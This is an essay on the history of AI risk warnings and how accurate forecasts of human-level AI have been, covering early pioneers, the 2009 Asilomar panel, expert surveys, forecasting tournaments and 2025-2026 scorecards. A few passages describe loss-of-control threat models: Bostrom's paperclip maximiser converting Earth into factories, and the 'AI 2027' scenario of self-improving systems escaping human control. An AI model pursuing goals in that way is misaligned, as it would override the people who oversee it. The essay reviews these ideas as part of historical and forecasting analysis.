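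Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, listed badly programmed superintelligence among the existential risks in a 2002 paper. The next year he described a machine that pursues its goal of making paper clips by turning the Earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but with a far more capable machine in charge. Like Omohundro's argument about drives a few years later, it was a direct reply to the point about desires, because the machine needs a goal but no human motive.

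### The Asilomar panel

AI researchers eventually considered the warnings formally. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, many of them leading researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

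*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman's interim report, says the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup studying the question suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panellists also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself.

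The interim report gives no probability, no date and little argument that loss of control was unlikely. It comes closest to giving a reason when it compares AI researchers with the biologists, who had faced sudden and rapid developments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. That was a fair description of 2009, but it is better evidence about the near future than about the long term, which was the panel's subject.

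Bart Selman of Cornell, the other chair, later recalled in his slides that the panel felt little urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and the panellists found them too alarmist. Selman also notes in *Intelligence Explosion* that the field did not anticipate deep learning's success, because many researchers had moved away from neural networks, the layered networks that deep learning trains. The breakthrough came in 2012, three years after the meeting. Selman saw it as evidence for Moravec's view about hardware, since the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more computing power and data.

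### How the sceptics' claims turned out

The Oxford University Press essay on Turing still relied on the argument from distance in 2018, after the early successes of deep learning. Turing had said in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a computer passed his test. The essay argues that progress since then gives no reason to doubt this, and that the time to plan for disaster is far off, "if it ever comes at all". It compares AI to space travel, which nobody calls a catastrophic risk just because astronauts might one day bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems. The comparison weakens the essay's case, because NASA did quarantine the first crews to return from the Moon, as a modest precaution against an unlikely danger.

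The essay does not mention Turing's bolder forecast for 2000. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a chatbot at the same time. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

The sceptics' other claims have a mixed record too.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Lighthill and colleagues: general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge are unrealistic before 2000 | Right |
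| Lighthill and colleagues: machine reading of handwriting appears "completely out of reach" | Wrong within about 25 years; banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s |
| Lighthill and colleagues: the outlook is poor for translation programs versatile enough to sell | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Dreyfus: digital computers can manage chess and Go only to a small extent | Wrong; a machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016 |
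| Dreyfus: digital computers cannot handle everyday language, riddles or distorted patterns | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Horvitz and Selman: large-scale loss of control is unlikely | Impossible to score, with no date or probability |
| Oxford University Press essay: no reason to doubt that Turing's test will stand until at least 2052 | Wrong for short conversations; a longer and harsher test could still be argued over |

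Lighthill in 1973 was a better guide to the next 25 years than Simon. But it is easy to look wise by predicting failure. A commenter on Armstrong and colleagues' *AI prediction case study 2* complained that Dreyfus was a stopped clock who always said "never". If a machine takes sixty years to arrive, and a sceptic says every year that it will not come within ten, he will be right for the first fifty years and wrong for the last ten, when people most need to know. Armstrong and colleagues reply that Dreyfus also got the reasons right, which I think is fair for 1965.

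Dreyfus's reasons explain both what he got right and what he got wrong. His case against rules is consistent with modern systems, because nobody wrote rules for them. Engineers train a neural network on examples, and it picks up patterns that no programmer could have listed. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer whose single components have no "simple, easily described functions". A neural network fits that description, but it runs on an ordinary digital computer, which Dreyfus had ruled out for such tasks. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion was also real, but the Go program of 2016 got round it by learning which few moves were worth examining.

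Samuel and McCarthy's point about desires was a sound reply to science fiction about robots, and it was true of every program that existed when they made it. It is weaker now because companies train their most capable systems partly by reward, and nobody fully understands what that training produces. McCarthy himself had set apart a similar case as possibly dangerous. It is still arguable whether current systems pursue goals persistently enough to threaten anyone.

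Those who called the warnings "too early" in 1972 were right that the danger was distant, but their advice to wait is harder to judge. Safeguards designed that year would have suited rule-based programs, which, as Powell points out, the field later largely abandoned for neural networks. But people could have worked on Wiener's problem of the badly stated purpose at any time, because it did not depend on any particular method. Waiting also requires somebody to notice when the danger is getting close, and in 2009 a panel of the field's leading researchers did not foresee the breakthrough that came three years later.

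## Were the early forecasts of human-level AI accurate?

Most predictions made before 1980 of when human-level AI would arrive were decades too early. Forecasts from the 1990s and 2000s look more accurate, although many of the dates they gave have not yet passed.

Judging the early forecasts depends on whether human-level AI exists yet, and people define it differently. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a writer on the future of technology, asked researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, reworded the question to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, took it to mean AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if it behaved differently. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes both replies and points out that readers of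 a brief survey would have misunderstood at least one of them.

By Nilsson's standard, human-level AI has not arrived as of late 2026, because AI still cannot do most manual jobs. By Wang's standard, performance alone could never show whether it has arrived. If the standard is roughly the full range of a person's intellectual work, informed people disagree about whether the best systems meet it, but almost nobody thinks a machine met it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Forecasts that human-level AI would arrive before then were therefore wrong, while later dates are still open to argument.

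### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, who thought human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion, estimated several times when such AI would arrive. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The range extends further above 20 years than below it, which is sensible because a project can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

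Good did not say how likely his range was to contain the answer. ChatGPT, whose release is the earliest arguable date for human-level AI, came out 63 years after he wrote. That is 3.15 times his central guess of 20 years, while the top of his range was 1.5 times that guess. If he meant the range as one standard deviation, a 68% chance, on a bell curve that measures ratios instead of years, he gave a wait that long a chance of about 1 in 400.

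But the guess applied only if somebody built the brain within 100 years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. So he was quite unsure whether anyone would build it by 2059, but nearly certain that if they did, it would be before 2022. The first opinion still looks reasonable.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave 1978 as his date for human-level AI, "for what it is worth". He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to reach that level but only about a million to produce humans, so he expected that getting from a lizard to a human baby would mostly require money, and that a baby Newton would require only a little more. From the number of cells in the human cortex, he estimated the total cost at between $50 million and $5 billion. This reasoning doesn't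 imply a date, and he gave no other grounds for 1978.

Good also described what might happen if he was wrong. Machines might reach a ceiling and be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, but this fallback describes the chatbots of 2022 much better than his main forecast does.

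In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good expected an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". Muehlhauser found a more specific date in the paper, about 1994 plus or minus 10 years. Good had lengthened his forecast from 16 years away in 1962 to 24 years away in 1970, but it was still too early.

His vaguest forecast, from 1965, scores best. He said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, not much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50%.

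### Turing's two forecasts

Turing predicted that by 2000, computers with a memory of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play his imitation game well. After five minutes of questions, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person. He was right about the memory, which ordinary desktop computers had by 2000, but no program could play the game that well.

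Turing's forecast was either 14 or 25 years too early, depending on which experiment one accepts. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, although critics objected that its supposed age and nationality excused its poor answers. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment left much less room for doubt. Turing's threshold of 30% was also fairly low, since a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA passed for human 23% of the time in the 2025 experiment.

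In 1952 Turing gave a longer forecast for a harder test, with a jury and no five-minute limit. On a BBC programme, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a machine that could stand a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would take at least 100 years. Because the tests differed, he could consistently have believed both forecasts. It is debatable whether a machine could already pass the harder test, since a determined expert with several hours would have a much better chance of catching it out. If a machine does pass before 2052, Turing's 1952 forecast will have been too cautious, even though his forecast for the five-minute test was too optimistic.

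### Two famous quotations

Popular accounts of early AI often rely on a quotation from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. In November 1970, Life magazine reported him as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

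Minsky vehemently denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser shows that the article was full of errors. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months almost unaided, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

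Minsky's own forecasts were still too optimistic. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which commits him to very little. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, the deadline for this forecast was 1997.

In the 1990s, Minsky recalled that around 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, when he estimated five to 500 years and said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". A range that wide is almost impossible to get wrong, but it is of little use for planning.

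The other famous quotation, from Herbert Simon, is genuine. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say which jobs people would keep, including manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

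Simon was wrong that machines would be capable of all work by 1980, even though he also expected people to go on doing some of it. The two expectations were consistent because he was applying the economists' principle of comparative advantage, which says that people will specialise in whatever they do least badly relative to machines, even if the machines could do everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to the secretary. Simon's claim about which work would stay with people has proved fairly accurate. His 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years was more clearly wrong, as it came true 30 years late.

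Famous optimists like Simon and Minsky did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, called these "nice bets" and asked how long he would have to wait.

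### The poll of 1972

The 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, which Michie published, gives a better idea of what the whole field thought. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. (AI Impacts says that almost all the respondents expected more than 20 years. The two accounts probably differ over how to count people who chose "20 years".)

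The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's forecasts expired in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they were wrong too, though the latest of their dates may turn out to be close. The 42% who answered "more than 50 years" were the largest group, and they were right, but their answer was also the easiest to defend because it had no upper limit. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

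If the middle group's guesses were evenly spaced, the median respondent expected human-level AI in about 2014, 20 years later than the date Good had published two years before. Firschein (1973), who tabulated the results, fairly summarized the field's opinion by describing machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

Experts who choose to publish a date may differ from experts who give one when asked, which could explain a gap like the one between Good and the poll. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, raises this possibility, and Armstrong and colleagues count the 1972 poll as one data point in its favour.

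### Ninety-five forecasts and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to judge the forecasts as a group. It uses the 95 dated predictions in Wang and Potter's collection. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts for AI slightly below or above human level.

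The predicted dates were often 50 years apart. Even after leaving out dates beyond 2100, Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation of 26 years. Most of the forecasters must therefore have been badly wrong, whatever the true date turns out to be.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about the field. The first, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, seems to be false. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, had some truth in it, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

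The cluster of forecasts around twenty years is weak evidence of bad faith or even of bias, because a forecaster who honestly thinks AI is fairly near has to choose some number. Twenty years may still be a convenient choice, close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years, every year, will eventually be right. A twenty-year forecast made in 1960 failed badly, but one made in 2010 points to 2030 and may turn out to be accurate.

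The study's most striking claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from laymen's. It compared the dates the two groups had given and argued that expertise would have made a visible difference. People often repeated this as a finding that experts were no more accurate, but the study could not have shown that directly, since most of the dates still lay in the future.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one of these was headed "expert authority". A mark there seems to have meant that an expert had given a date without further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The mark appeared on 62 predictions and was absent from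 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had reported for experts and non-experts. Sotala said the column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both men accepted that the finding was unsound.

So the "non-experts" included experts who had given reasons. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a layman, while Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article, counted as an expert. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim about experts in 2014, two years before Grace found the error, so the 2014 version fails as well.

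Armstrong then properly sorted the forecasters into four groups. One group was researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work directly towards human-level AI instead of on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
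| All | 36% | 22% |

Of these groups, the people with the least connection to the subject gave the latest dates, but the samples are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a group of only eight "others", in which case the 50% is four people.

Some of the study's findings hold regardless of who counted as an expert. The predicted dates were scattered, many clustered around 20 years ahead, and they did not fit the joke about death. The theoretical argument also holds. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research which found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI have neither advantage, because no such machine has ever existed and they may die before they learn whether they were right.

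They also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Grind needs only steady work, so people can forecast it fairly well, which they can't do for insight. The example given of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Its age suggested to them that a solution was not imminent, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. Forecasting AI is harder still, because forecasters do not know which insights are missing.

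### Why published dates lean early

Even if every forecaster is honest and careful, the forecasts that reach the public may not be typical of what informed people think. One reason is that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to become experts in it, since someone who thinks it is 200 years off has little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Optimists choosing the field would explain this gap, but so would AGI researchers knowing something the others did not, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

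Other biases affect which opinions get into print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several:

- People tend to state views that will surprise others, which favours both very early and very late dates.
- Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book.
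- Collectors of forecasts may record "AI will arrive by this date" and ignore "it will not". Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, once bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the database counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.
- Some late dates leave no trace to collect. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each privately expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will put it in their books, and the rest will have no reason to mention it.

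AI Impacts estimated the size of the publication effects by comparing public statements with surveys, where people answer because someone asked them. The medians differed by less than a decade. (Surveys have their own problem, that some people do not reply, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023.)

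The published forecasts also come from a small circle. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a revised version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, or Kruel's interviews. Many of these people talked to one another, so their dates may agree because they shared an argument, which makes the 65 forecasts much weaker evidence than 65 independent opinions would be.

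All this suggests moving published dates later, perhaps by decades. Doing so would have improved almost every forecast from the 1960s, but it may well have made forecasts from after 2000 less accurate. An AGI researcher who said in 2005 that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away was predicting 2015 to 2030. In 2026, that looks more sensible than the "more than 75 years" that half of the outsiders chose, even if AGI research attracts optimists.

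### Forecasts now coming due

Kurzweil made enough short-range forecasts for others to check his record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions about computers in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers a list in random order to work through. The volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 judgements in all:

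| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

Kurzweil was right, or roughly right, 42% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed because many of the predictions were quite specific and therefore easy to get wrong. It is hard to judge how impressive this is without knowing how well another informed forecaster would have done in 1999.

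Kurzweil's own assessments were much more favourable than those of independent judges, who found him right 42% of the time. Reviews he commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, and later with 127 out of 147. If he believes he was right about 90% of the time, he is not learning much from his mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method, extending the steady growth in computing power and asking what people would do with it, deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

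Ray Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test may still prove to be one of his best. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version four years before his deadline, but his bet with Mitch Kapor sets a much harder test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

In his 1993 paper *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He meant "superhuman" strictly, and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, by which time many of the founders' dates had passed. At the end of 2026, his forecast has four years left and looks much more plausible than Good's did 33 years after he made it.

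## How accurate have forecasts been since 2016?

Most forecasters before 1980 expected human-level AI decades too soon. Since 2016 the more common mistake has been to expect progress too late, at least in language, programming and mathematics. The evidence is also better than for earlier decades, because several groups have asked large numbers of people what would happen by specific dates and later checked the answers.

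### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, for which the team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and again in 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals.

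Her main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of human-level AI, since it covers plumbing as well as physics. She asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same question.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
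|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap of about 70 years or more between the last two columns suggests that many respondents did not have a settled opinion. Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents were given chances of 10%, 50% and 90% and named a year for each, while the other half were given three years and named a chance for each. In 2023 the first method produced a forecast of 17 years until human-level AI, and the second produced 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they fit a curve to each person's answers and average all the curves.

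Researchers barely moved their date for human-level AI between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also gave 2060. It reports that some of the 2016 respondents answered again and moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to mean much. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT came out, the date moved 13 years earlier. Researchers had probably changed their minds, because even the question wording that produces late dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the whole 2022 sample had.

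The 13-year shift for human-level AI was roughly in proportion to the shift for shorter-term tasks, whose dates moved only one year on average. A task that was five years away in 2022 would have been three years away in 2023, a cut of two-fifths. Human-level AI went from 38 years away to 24, which is proportionally a slightly smaller cut.

There has been at least one later round, a 2024 survey. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results "should be out soon".

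### How the short-term milestones turned out

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but Grace also asked researchers in 2016 about 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that the researchers had expected AI to achieve about nine of these by early 2023, and that it had achieved ten. Their Brier score was 0.19, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The score worsened to about 0.27 both when he multiplied all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 and when he divided them by 1.5, so the forecasts were not, overall, much too early or too late.

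The essayist Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six tasks that AI managed earlier than the 2016 researchers expected and six on which it was late. The researchers correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Grace had kept the old list of tasks, including several that AI had already done. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT first managed three months after the survey closed.

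Alexander suggests that people asked about distant technology answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable, and give much the same length whenever they are asked. If something happens in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will have been off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation. The surveys were six years apart, so constant answers would have made the typical predicted date six years later, but it became only three years later.

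He counted nine early arrivals and no late ones for the 2022 survey, but none of the forecasts could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest date the researchers had given for any task was 2024. Better evidence of error is that AI could do eight of the 32 tasks before the date by which the researchers had given it a 10% chance of doing so. If they had judged those chances well, this would have happened with about three tasks.

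At least one of the longer forecasts also looks wrong now. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take almost 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Nine years later, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

Robots have been slower. The 2016 researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within six years, so they thought it far easier than the Putnam. By 2023 no machine could. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. (Researchers in both surveys thought that the video game Angry Birds would fall first or nearly first, and it was still standing in 2023.)

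### The persuasion tournament

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which they predicted AI scores on two benchmark tests, MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects). The real scores fell in "the far right tail" of their predictions, and forecasts in a second contest, for 2023, were also too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which superforecasters made the largest errors and machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year.

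A larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, supports the detailed account. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone and in teams over four stages, explained their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out on the long-range questions, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, which meant someone could win money by correctly predicting a mistaken consensus.

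The two groups did not persuade each other. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

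They also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports median dates of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts, only nine of whom answered. The question described a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game.

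The forecasters' long-range estimates were not always consistent. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that AI would be "transformative" by 2070, which the organisers defined as the world economy growing more than 15% in a year. They gave only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, although any such growth by 2070 would also count towards the 2100 forecast. The AI experts' estimates were even less consistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

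Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
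| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' Brier score on that question was therefore (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. A guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The two scores are close, even though the experts had thought the gold medal almost four times as likely as the other group did, because Brier scores differ little between small probabilities when the event happens. Both groups underestimated all four results, which is more serious than a single surprise. But the results are not independent, since they all depend on progress in language models, and one unexpected burst of progress would raise all four.

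Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, perhaps partly because climate technology progressed more slowly than either group expected. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate.

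Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but even the medians did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

### Did people who feared AI more forecast better?

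The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the questions that have been resolved with his or her estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give no reason to put more weight on the fears of the people who gave high odds of disaster.

This result is evidence against dismissing the worriers as bad forecasters, and equally against treating their record as vindication. But it is a weak test of knowledge about AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. Someone who foresaw the olympiad medal could have lost that advantage by forecasting hydrogen poorly.

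In a later survey, conducted around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what would happen in AI during 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
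|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
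| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

So a worried group whose members mostly expected human-level AI soon was roughly right about the benchmarks, unlike the forecasters of 2021 and 2022. Within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect high test scores and still expect a long wait for human-level AI if they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

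Nearly everyone underestimated AI revenue, which is a rough measure of whether customers find AI useful. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third of the 421, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", the best-known recent forecast to predict faster progress than occurred. It is a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research, the systems improve very quickly, and people risk losing control of them. It includes many specific claims about 2025 so that others could check them.

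The AI Futures Project did the first check of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which puts progress on the measurable claims at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. Forecasters often grade their own work generously, as Kurzweil did, so the project deserves credit for reporting that its forecast was too fast. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's main events would still come before 2030, much sooner than the typical surveyed researcher expected human-level AI.

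*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), kept by an outside reader, follows 53 of the story's predictions. By April 2026, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were only starting to show or could not yet be tested. Its headline figure of 51% combines the predictions that are confirmed, ahead or on track. That is fair but generous, because a prediction on track in April can still fail by December, and the hardest predictions to get right are the ones about 2027.

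The "AI 2027" writers have revised their forecasts more than once. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had postponed his date for an automated coder to late 2029, then in early 2026 moved it up to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. That update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

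Other forecasters changed their dates in similar ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the forecasts of a number of well-known people. Only one of them moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who already takes account of all the evidence should not be able to predict which way her forecast will move next. When a whole group moves later and then earlier together, its members may be reacting to the same news or to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

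Like "AI 2027", the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" made a bold forecast. It predicted AGI, or roughly human-level AI, by 2027. A scorecard of the same name, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away.

### Where forecasts stood in 2026

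The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a system that does better than 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters.

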